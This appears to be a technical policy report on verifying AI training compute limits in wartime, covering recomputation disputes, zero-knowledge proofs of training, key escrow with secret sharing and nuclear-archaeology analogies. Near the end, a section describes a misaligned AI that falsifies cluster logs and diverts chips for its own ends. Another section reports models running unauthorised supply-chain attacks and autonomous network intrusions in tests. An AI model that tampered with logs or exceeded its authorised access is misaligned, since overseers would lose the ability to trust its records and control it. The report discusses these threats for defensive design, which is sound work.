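If the prover insists that its result is right, the two sides can use Arun and colleagues' procedure for such disputes. Both sides repeat the disputed stretch of training and hash their weights at, say, 20 points. If all the hashes match, the recorded result was wrong, and the prover has to explain why. If not, they find the first point at which the hashes differ, repeat only the part just before it with more closely spaced hashes, and continue until they have isolated one training step. Within that step, they find the first operation on which they disagree, such as a single matrix multiplication. A referee then recomputes only that operation,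 which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so a neutral state with little hardware could do it. The method works only if the computation is exactly repeatable.

The kind of error can also help inspectors tell a chip fault from a false record. A chip fault usually disturbs one step, but the model stays close to its previous state and still shows signs of having memorized earlier data. If a prover has joined two different runs, nearly every weight changes at once, and the model no longer shows signs of having memorized the data recorded before the join.

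Inspectors can also count the mismatches. Suppose tests before the break showed that faults affect 0.1 per cent of honest training steps. A sample of 300 steps would then contain at least one fault in 26 per cent of honest cases, but three or more in only about 0.4 per cent. After one mismatch, it would make sense to check more steps nearby before accusing anyone, but three would be much harder for the prover to explain as faults.

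Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. A war makes that finding harder to reach, because unstable power, damaged cooling and improvised repairs could all cause more chip errors than occurred in the peacetime tests, and a party that cheated could blame those errors for its false records.

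## Could zero-knowledge proofs spare states from opening their records?

To let inspectors repeat part of a training run, the prover has to bring its weights, data and code to a site where another state's computers process them. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that step, because the prover would do the calculations on its own machines and give inspectors a file that proves the records are genuine without revealing anything else about them. Cankaya treats such proofs as a tentative "plan B" for his verification system, in case they mature enough to replace the sealed evaluation site.

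A simple example shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that their colours differ without revealing which is red. The friend holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Anna could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but still does not know which ball is red.

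### What the prover would have to prove

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the prover shows that a permitted training program, applied to a committed dataset and publicly known starting weights, produced the weights behind a given hash. Under a limit on compute, the claim about each declared run in the running example would be longer: training these committed starting weights with this committed code on this committed dataset produced these committed checkpoints and took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors would see only the commitments and the number of operations.

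### Turning training into equations

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover first has to write the computation as a very long list of equations. The equations use a finite field, usually the whole numbers below some large prime, where results wrap around like the hours on a clock. Arithmetic in a finite field never needs rounding. The prover then commits to all the intermediate values and proves that they satisfy every equation.

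Checking the equations one by one would take at least as long as the training, so proof systems use random tests that cover many at once. Freivalds' algorithm is a simple test for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where a semicolon starts a new row:

A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), C = (19, 22; 43, 50)

The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say r = (2, 3). B × r is (28, 38), and A × (28, 38) is (104, 236). C × r is also (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 23 instead of 22, C × r would have started with 107. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the test takes three million small multiplications, compared with a billion for the full multiplication.

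In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover answers such tests about values hidden inside commitments, so the verifier never sees the matrices. Most systems for large models use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of questions. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The prover can also derive the random questions from a hash of its own commitments, so nobody has to be present to ask them and the proof is a file that anyone can check years later.

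### Why rounding gets in the way

Freivalds' test works because A × (B × r) and C × r add up the same products in a different order. On an AI chip the order changes the result, as in the earlier example where 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 came to either 100 or 101. The test would therefore reject a prover whose chips had worked correctly.

Earlier zero-knowledge proof systems convert the model to whole numbers and prove the converted calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, accept this for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove the calculation the chips performed. A training run in whole numbers would end at different weights, so its proof would not match the committed checkpoints.

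Exact arithmetic is also slow because AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while finite fields need 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to handle every intermediate value, which takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory for one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, according to Xia and colleagues.

### What existing systems can prove

Early proof systems for language models covered inference. ZKML took about an hour to prove one calculation by a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM needed less than 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one text.

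Training is harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight. zkDL, from 2023, proved each training step in under a second for a network of 10 million weights, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), can prove a training run without fixing the number of steps in advance. It takes about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, an image classifier, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT*. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended proofs to large language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

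The table gives some of the best results from 2025 and 2026, collected by Xia and colleagues. The hardware and settings differ too much to rank the results.

| System | What the prover proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | One inference | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
| DeepProve | A whole generated answer | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 1 minute per 86 tokens |
| Attestable | Inference | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 1 second per 53 tokens |
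| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step | Not stated | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on a 512-token text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of verification researchers, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Proofs of training are far behind. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as performing it. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, proving one of the example's nine-day runs on the same cluster would take about 250 years.

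Proof software can also contain errors that make it accept false claims. In the version of zkLLM's code that Xia and colleagues modified, someone could alter the model's weights and the proof would still pass.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, similarly propose proving that a model is close to an optimum. Test scores could help enforce a treaty that required safety tests, but they cannot enforce a limit on compute, because the number of operations that training took cannot be worked out from a score.

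### Cheaper checks on work for customers

The prover in the example attributes most of its chip time to serving customers, and inspectors may not need full proofs for that work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values computed for an answer in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random value in the last layer, and the prover opens it along with the values that feed into it. The verifier checks the arithmetic against the model's weights, then moves to one of those inputs and repeats the process back to the customer's question.

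This takes the prover milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights, it reliably exposed answers from a substantially different model. But Anchuri and colleagues' method reveals the values it opens, so the prover would have to accept small leaks or add a zero-knowledge layer. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its commitment scheme added only 0.97 per cent to the prover's computing time.

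A valid proof can also mislead inspectors about how much computing took place. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider chooses a large model's weights so that the provider can replace most of the calculation with a much smaller one and still pass the proof check. A prover could use this to fill its registry by proving that a huge model had answered millions of questions, when its chips had done a fraction of the work and spent the rest of their time on a forbidden run.

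### The June 2026 blueprint

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of frontier training look impractical only because earlier systems prove every operation in the wrong kind of arithmetic. Their design covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the prover writes a specification of one complete training step, including the size of each layer, the number formats and the order of additions. It keeps the specification secret and publishes H(H(specification) ‖ dataset root ‖ starting-weights root).
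2. Inspectors pick random items from the committed dataset. The prover runs one step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and the prover publishes the roots in a chain.
4. Taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic independently.
5. When the run ends, inspectors sign the last link of the chain. They then reveal a random seed, to which they had committed before the run, that selects the steps and values to check.
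6. The prover reruns the selected steps on its own chips, and proves that the results match its own roots and the taps' hashes.

The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The prover's chips supply the training results, and the virtual machine checks a random sample of them instead of repeating the training. To deal with rounding, it splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and expresses the chip's rounding rules as equations between them. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. The combined proof would be about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop could check it in milliseconds.

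To enforce a limit on compute, each proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ limit

The specification fixes the number of operations per step, so a prover could cheat only by hiding a larger model, extra steps or extra data. A larger model would not fit the tree of committed weights. Extra steps would cause extra exchanges between servers, which inspectors could count in the taps' records. If the prover trained on twice the declared data, half the steps would use documents from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding such a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checks for all three kinds of cheating would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

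### Why the cost estimates differ so much

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the total overhead on training at about 2 to 10 per cent for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Only the first figure in this table is a measurement.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of training | Measured with 7 billion weights on 8 chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% of training | Estimate for optimised code |
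| Proving one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, or $14,000 | Estimate |
| About 10,600 proofs, mostly of single operations | $326,000, or 0.33% of training | Estimate |
| Reaching a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimate |

Baker and colleagues reportedly estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times the computation needed for training. That figure is for the older approach, in which the prover proves all of the training. In the newer approach, the prover proves very few steps, and the 2 to 10 per cent overhead comes mostly from keeping the training repeatable and hashing its results so that the prover could prove any step if asked.

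Proving every step would still be unaffordable. A run of 100,000 steps that costs $100 million costs $1,000 per step, and the blueprint's proof of a full step costs 14 times that, even though it checks only a sample of the values within the step. That proof also covers a batch of only 2,048 tokens. By the blueprint's figures for the size of the run, each step would contain tens of thousands of such batches, so inspectors would have to sample batches too or pay far more.

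The saving therefore has the usual weakness of random sampling. If one step in 100,000 were false, checking 1,000 at random would miss it 99 per cent of the time.

The hashing estimate may be optimistic. Xia and colleagues cite a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and slows training by 11 to 36 per cent. Repeatability could also add more overhead than estimated, because frontier runs often split single layers among several chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that, for the large transfers this involves, the repeatable settings they tested reduced bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. They expect custom software to solve this.

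### What the blueprint leaves out

The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that both are increasingly important at the frontier. The design also does not cover runs spread over several data centres, and the taps cannot capture traffic between chips in the same server.

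The protocol's designers list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Nobody has done this yet, and their first target is a model with only a million weights. If that fails, they would have to redesign the protocol. They also expect between 100 and 1,000 undetected chip errors in a run of this size, any of which could make an honest prover's proof fail.

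The 36-month estimate depends on progress on several of these problems at once. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a Manifund funding request for follow-up work, one of the three researchers sought about $8,000 a month to work on the theory, while another team would build the prototypes.

### Proving during the break or after it

A prover that makes its proofs during the break can delete the underlying data soon afterwards. In the blueprint, it would keep the weights from only the latest 100 steps, about 81 terabytes. Since no inspectors would be there to choose which steps to prove, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using a public random beacon. The prover commits to a stretch of training, and the next beacon number selects steps from it. The prover then has to prove those steps before a deadline, and missing it counts as a failure.

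The commitment has to reach outside witnesses before the beacon number is published, because a prover that already knew which steps were selected could falsify the others. At five seconds a step, 100 steps take about eight minutes. If a cut cable delayed the commitments for 60 days, the prover would have to keep 60 days of data.

If the estimates hold, one early full-step proof a day would use only about 0.3 per cent of the example cluster's capacity. The larger drawback is that the choice of steps is final. If a defector later told inspectors about a suspicious week, the inspectors could not ask for more proofs from it. If someone found an error in the proof software, the data for a new proof would be gone. Proofs based on elliptic curves, including those of zkLLM and VeriLoRA, could also lose their value once quantum computers can break that cryptography. Hash-based proofs, which the blueprint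 uses, are probably safer.

If the prover waits until the inspectors return, the inspectors can choose which steps to check, and the prover can use better software and faster chips. But the prover must either have saved the training state at every step or regenerate it from snapshots. With snapshots a thousand steps apart, each sampled step requires about 500 steps of retraining on average. A sample of 300 steps could therefore take nearly as much computing as one of the three declared runs. The prover would also be unable to prove anything if the archive burned down. A proof made earlier would take up only 200 kilobytes, so a third country could easily have stored it.

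A state could combine both approaches by hashing the intermediate values throughout, proving a few steps as it goes, and keeping snapshots for later questions. Xia and colleagues list "commit first, prove later" among the field's open problems because nobody yet knows how low the overhead of continuous commitment can go or how much data the prover should keep.

### Runs that the prover never declared

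Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a state described its declared runs correctly, but not that it declared every run. Each proof's running total counts only the operations in one run, so a state could provide valid proofs for three runs and still conceal a fourth.

Proofs could help expose a fourth run only if they accounted for all of the cluster's time, including the hours spent serving customers. Inspectors would then have to rule out models that only appear to need a lot of computing. They would also need the taps, which the prover controls during a break. If inspectors could not trust the taps, the proofs would still show that someone performed the sampled steps, but not that this cluster performed them in the declared month.

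*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing directly for the absence of frontier training. It argues that inference naturally divides into separate compartments, while frontier training cannot. A data centre might therefore prove that its work was compartmentalised without revealing what the work was. Such a proof could cover undeclared runs at a known site, but not runs at a secret data centre, because its owner would never be asked for one.

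## Who should hold the records and keys during a war?

Inspectors need the original snapshots, data and code to repeat part of a training run after the break, so someone has to keep these records safe throughout the war. The prover could keep everything at home and send only hashes abroad. Or it could deposit encrypted copies abroad and either keep the key or split it among several custodians (parties that hold sealed records or keys during the break).

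| | Records at home, only hashes abroad | Copies abroad, key at home | Copies abroad, key split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can destroy the evidence? | The prover, or an enemy missile | The prover, by erasing the key | Custodians, if too many lose their shares or copies |
| Who can withhold it? | The prover | The prover | Enough custodians acting together |
| Who can steal it? | Anyone who breaks into the prover's archive | Also anyone who gets both a foreign copy and the key | Also anyone who gets a foreign copy and enough shares |
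| Who can leak it? | The prover's staff | The prover's staff | The prover's staff, or enough custodians together |

In Cankaya's system overview, the records stay with the prover and not even encrypted copies leave the building, on the assumption that the verifier would steal the weights if it could. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request. A prover would then need its customers' help to falsify those records, though a state at war can put a lot of pressure on its own companies.

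Storing encrypted copies abroad mainly protects an honest prover, whose evidence would survive an air raid. It also makes a false claim that the evidence was lost less believable. A missile could plausibly destroy an archive, but losing the key is less plausible because it is only 32 bytes long and the prover could keep a dozen copies. The prover could still refuse to hand over the key. Only splitting the key among several parties would remove the prover's ability to block access, and a state might reject splitting it for that reason.

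The volume of data limits what can go abroad. The three declared runs in the running example would produce about 450 full snapshots, or 1.8 petabytes, which would fit on 65 hard drives costing about €32,000. One drive holds the snapshots from nearly ten hours of training, so a courier could carry them out if the cables were cut. The recorded network traffic could fill 68,000 drives, so most of it would have to stay in the country.

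Custodians should hash each encrypted file on arrival and sign a receipt containing the hash. If the file no longer matches the receipt after the war, the custodian damaged it. If it matches but decrypts to nonsense, the prover deposited it that way.

### A stolen checkpoint is a working model

A stolen checkpoint is a powerful AI model that the thief can use at once, whereas a stolen list of warheads doesn't give the thief a weapon. If the declared models have 405 billion weights, as in the storage example, each fits in the memory of 11 H100 chips, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. Without the theft, training such a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would take someone with 1,000 chips almost two and a half years.

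Escrowing checkpoints could spread the capability that the agreement was meant to limit, because each copy held abroad is another target for theft. Depositing fewer of them barely helps, since a thief needs only one good checkpoint. The prover could instead deposit only the data, code and settings, which are of little use to a thief without a large cluster. But these also contain trade secrets, and inspectors need a checkpoint to rerun a segment from the middle of a training run.

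### How to split a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Ordinary locks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, so Shamir uses a polynomial instead.

For a key that any two of three holders can rebuild, the polynomial is a straight line, since two points determine a line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The prover picks a random slope, say 3, and computes f(x) = 7 + 3x for each holder:

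- Holder 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- Holder 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

If holders 2 and 3 meet, they can see from their shares, 2 and 5, that the line rises by 3 per step. Going back two steps from holder 2's share gives the secret, 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holder 3 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets produces the share 5 with exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 0 does so with a slope of 9, and a secret of 1 with a slope of 5.

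For larger groups, the prover uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* explains that any k of the polynomial's values determine it, while k − 1 values reveal nothing about the secret. This secrecy does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, so a quantum computer could not break it.

The prover should split the key rather than the archive, because each share is as large as the secret being split. A real key needs a prime of about 256 bits, so each share would fit on a printed card.

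Before the break, the custodians can also create a public key whose private half exists only as shares. The prover could then encrypt new records throughout the war without contacting anyone. To decrypt the records, the custodians would each apply their own share and combine the results, so no one would ever hold the whole private key. An archive meant to stay secret for decades would need a public-key method that resists quantum computers.

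### Choosing the threshold for seven custodians

Suppose that two of the seven custodians belong to the prover's bloc, two to the verifier's, and three are neutral. Suppose also that each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its share during the break and a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. These rates are only illustrative. The chance that at least m of the seven suffer a mishap of probability p is

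P(at least m) = Σ C(7, i) p^i (1 − p)^(7−i), summed from i = m to 7

where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i custodians from seven. For leaks, m is k. For losses, m is 8 − k, the number of lost shares that leaves fewer than k.

| Shares needed (k) | Chance that too few survive | Chance that enough leak | Neutrals the verifier's bloc needs to open the archive early | Neutrals the prover's bloc needs to block its opening |
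|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0006% | 4.4% | 0 | Cannot block it |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.0006% | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 15% | Under 0.0001% | Cannot open it | 0 |

One argument for requiring five shares to open the archive is that nobody can recall a leaked model, whereas the hashes would survive the loss of the archive. But the prover's bloc would then need only one neutral custodian to block the opening, and a state that had cheated would try hard to find one. Four seems the better choice. It also provides the protection Shamir described for such schemes: the archive can still be opened after half the shares are lost, and thieves who hold all but one of the remaining shares cannot open it.

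Even experts have made the mistake of requiring every share of a key. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) split the key to its own election among three trustees and required all three shares. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his, and the association had to annul the election, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It then switched to requiring two of the three shares, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

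### False shares and old shares

A dishonest prover could hand out shares that do not fit together, and the custodians might discover this only after the war. Verifiable secret sharing, in a version that the cryptographer Paul Feldman published in 1987, lets each holder check its share on receipt. In the small example, the prover publishes powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps. For the secret 7 it publishes 2^7, which leaves a remainder of 13, and for the slope 3 it publishes 2^3 = 8. Holder 3, whose share is 5, compares two results:

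- 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9
- 13 × 8^3 = 6,656, which also leaves 9

A false share would fail this test. Anyone could find the secret in this example by trying every power, because the numbers are so small. No ordinary computer can find it when the numbers are very large, but a quantum computer could, so a long-lived archive needs a variant whose published values reveal nothing about the secret.

Valid shares prove only that the custodians hold parts of some key, not necessarily the one that opens the archive. The custodians should therefore occasionally decrypt a test file together, perhaps a snapshot from the first minutes of a run, when the model is still worthless. This would also reveal a lost share before anyone needed it.

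Over a long war, a thief could collect shares one at a time. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues) describes a defense: the holders periodically renew their shares without changing the secret. In the example, they add the line 4x, which is zero at x = 0, and their shares become 3, 10 and 6. A thief who combined holder 1's old share, 10, with holder 2's new one, also 10, would get a flat line and the wrong secret, 10. In practice, each holder contributes its own random change so that nobody controls the result. With monthly renewal, the thief would have one month, instead of 18, to obtain four shares.

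Renewal requires communication, which a war disrupts. In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse describe a protocol that tolerates some attacks that slow computers or delay messages.

Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing schemes that combine renewal with verifiable shares and proposed repairs. However good the protocol is, nobody can confirm that a custodian has erased its old share, and a custodian that is cut off during a renewal is left with a useless share.

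### Releasing records on a date

A time lock would open the archive without any custodian's consent. One kind is a puzzle solved by squaring a number repeatedly. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding computers does not speed up the solution.

The difficulty is predicting how fast future computers will be. In 1999, the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that he expected would take 35 years to solve. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. If the estimate for an 18-month lock were off by the same factor, the lock would open in less than two months, in the middle of the war. A quantum computer could bypass this kind of puzzle.

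Another kind of lock relies on a network such as drand, whose members jointly publish a new signature at regular intervals. A prover can encrypt a file so that only a particular future signature opens it. The prover still has to trust the network's members as custodians, because enough of them could collude to produce the signature early, and the file stays locked if the network shuts down before that signature is due.

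Both kinds of lock open at a time set in advance, whether or not the war is over. If they open too soon, the enemy can read current military records, and if they open too late, the inspectors have to wait. A lock set for ten years might still be a useful backup in case too many custodians lose their shares, as long as the prover accepts that its enemy will eventually read the files.

### Candidates for neutral custody

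The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations already allows a state that breaks off relations to entrust its embassy, including the archives, to a third state that the host accepts. Switzerland took on this role for the United States in Iran in 1980. Such a protecting power could hold sealed drives in the prover's own capital, so the records would never leave the country. The drives would have legal protection but not physical protection, though. The militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 took its files and pieced shredded documents back together.

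Neutrality does not guarantee trustworthy cryptography either. For decades, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states can compel companies to disclose data, and that they gain leverage over a foreign owner that depends on them. Spreading the shares across several legal systems limits what any one government can do.

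International organisations have more relevant experience. According to AMC Insights, they use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly, and the nuclear test-ban organisation's monitoring system has 337 facilities. But rivals rarely involve such organisations in bilateral agreements. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements. Two AI powers that reached an agreement would probably have to create a custodian for it or borrow one from a multilateral treaty.

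Spies also target such bodies. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

Archives built to outlast disasters offer a simpler model. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on a Norwegian Arctic island, stores sealed boxes that only the depositor may open. An agricultural research centre made the first withdrawal in 2015, after the Syrian war cut it off from its seed bank near Aleppo. A former coal mine nearby holds data on film, including 21 terabytes of software that GitHub deposited on 186 reels. At that density, one 4-terabyte checkpoint would need about 35 reels, so film is better suited to hashes, code and key shares. Norway belongs to NATO, which might rule Svalbard out for some states.

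Harack and colleagues propose opening the records in a data centre that both sides have verified. They think states could have such a data centre within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### The case against key escrow

Security researchers have opposed key escrow since the 1990s, when the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the escrow feature and still encrypt their calls. In 1997 and again in 2015, leading cryptographers argued more broadly that escrow creates new flaws by making systems more complex, and that a store of keys is a very tempting target for attackers. Escrow also prevents the sensible precaution of deleting keys as soon as they are no longer needed.

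A treaty archive would avoid some of these problems. The governments in those debates wanted quick, routine and secret access to the communications of millions of people. Treaty custodians would serve a few states that had agreed to the arrangement, and might open the archive once, in front of both sides, after weeks of preparation. They could keep their key shares on paper in vaults.

The objection about targets becomes stronger because one key might protect several frontier models. The objection about deletion applies in full, since delayed verification depends on keeping data that a cautious company would erase. A reasonable compromise would be to split the key only for the registry, code and settings. The checkpoints, whether stored at home or abroad, would stay under the prover's own key. The prover could then refuse access to the most dangerous files, but inspectors would still have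 a detailed account to test if it did.

### Strikes, and proof that the copies still exist

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Brookings adds that water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage, and that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety.

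The attack hit two countries in one morning, so custodians in the same region do not fail independently. If each of the seven custodians had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its share, the chance of having fewer than four shares left would be 0.3 per cent. If a single attack destroyed two shares and the other five custodians still faced that 10 per cent risk, the chance would rise to 8 per cent.

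An archive is easier to protect than a data centre because drives in storage need no power or cooling, and 65 of them fit in a cupboard. Custodians can also divide the encrypted archive with an erasure code, which adds redundant data so that, for example, any four of seven pieces can rebuild it. For a 1.8-petabyte archive, each piece would be 0.45 petabytes and all seven would total 3.15 petabytes, compared with 12.6 for seven full copies.

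Someone has to check that the custodians still hold their pieces. A checker who has the root of a Merkle tree over the encrypted file can request random blocks and verify each one against the root. If a custodian has lost 1 per cent of the blocks, 459 random requests have a 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one missing block. Smaller losses may escape notice, but the custodian could repair them if each piece contains enough redundancy.

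These checks do not reveal where the data are. Seven custodians might all rent space from the same cloud company. Cankaya describes timed challenges, in which a slow answer suggests that a machine fetched the data from elsewhere. A server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds but takes one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server's. He knows of no demonstration that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's.

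Timing is much less precise for archives on hard drives, because a drive can take ten milliseconds to find a block, long enough for a signal to travel to a site 1,000 kilometres away and back. Inspectors from a neutral state could instead visit the vault, connect a few drives and read random blocks.

### Attacks by AI systems

Custodians that stay online face much more capable attackers than they did a year ago. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, without human help. In April, the best model had solved a smaller, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

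The institute had spent five months building the harder network, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. But a state could run its own model without safeguards, and at that price it could attack all seven custodians for less than $1,200.

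A 5 per cent chance of each share leaking is therefore too optimistic for shares on networked computers. If each share has a 30 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least four of the seven leak rises to 13 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it rises to 50 per cent. If all seven custodians run the same software, one flaw could expose every share at once, whatever the threshold.

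The best defence is to keep the shares and encrypted copies offline until the parties agree to open them. Custodians would then have to exchange share renewals by courier instead of over a network, and less often. They should also use software from different developers. Records kept in their home country need offline copies too, because an intruder who cannot decrypt an archive can still erase it.

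### An AI system that alters the logs

The prover's own AI could also be the attacker. A misaligned system, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might have access to the logs because it helps to run the cluster. It could use chips for its own purposes and record the time as spent serving customers. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on. The finding is a reason not to give one model control over both the logs and the software that commits them, although it does not show that any model has altered training logs.

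Hashes held by outside witnesses would stop the AI from rewriting old records unnoticed, but not from deleting them or writing false ones to begin with. The prover's government might then sign a false declaration in good faith, and inspectors would find what looked like deliberate cheating by the state.

Simple recording devices reduce this risk. Cankaya recommends network taps with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram, so an AI that controlled the servers could not make the taps report false hashes. The prover could add write-once storage and require people to approve any deletion. Cankaya also envisages AI agents helping to examine the records. These agents should not be copies of the model under investigation. A government worried about losing control of its own AI would have reason to keep such logs even if no rival ever asked to see them.

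## What can be reconstructed if records are missing or false?

Suppose the inspectors in the running example return to find that the archive has burned down or that its logs contradict one another. Nuclear inspectors often face a similar problem, because several states made plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons, for decades before any outsider could check how much. Researchers have developed ways to estimate this past production from physical traces, a field called nuclear archaeology.

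Fetter (1993) explained in *Nuclear Archaeology* that inspectors need such traces even when they have the paperwork, because people who know a plant well can invent a false but consistent operating history for it. Investigators can at least date old paper records from their fibres and ink, but a state could alter computer files without leaving any sign.

### Traces in reactors and enrichment plants

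A reactor makes plutonium when its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Some neutrons instead strike permanent parts of the core, such as the graphite blocks around the fuel, and change atoms there. The operator can remove the fuel and the plutonium, but the changed atoms stay in the graphite.

The graphite isotope ratio method uses traces of boron in these blocks. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly does, so the ratio of the two falls as the reactor runs. Roughly,

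R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

where R₀ is the original ratio, σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. In natural boron the ratio is about 0.25. If a sample shows 0.04, σΦ is about 1.8. Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, simulated North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and found that a reading of 0.04 corresponds to about 1.5 × 10^21 neutrons per square centimetre. A computer model of the reactor then converts that number into the plutonium made near the sample. To estimate the total for the whole core, inspectors need several hundred samples, according to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013).

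The graphite shows how many neutrons the reactor produced but not what the operator did with them. Fetter warned that inspectors can hardly tell whether the reactor made plutonium or tritium, a form of hydrogen also used in weapons.

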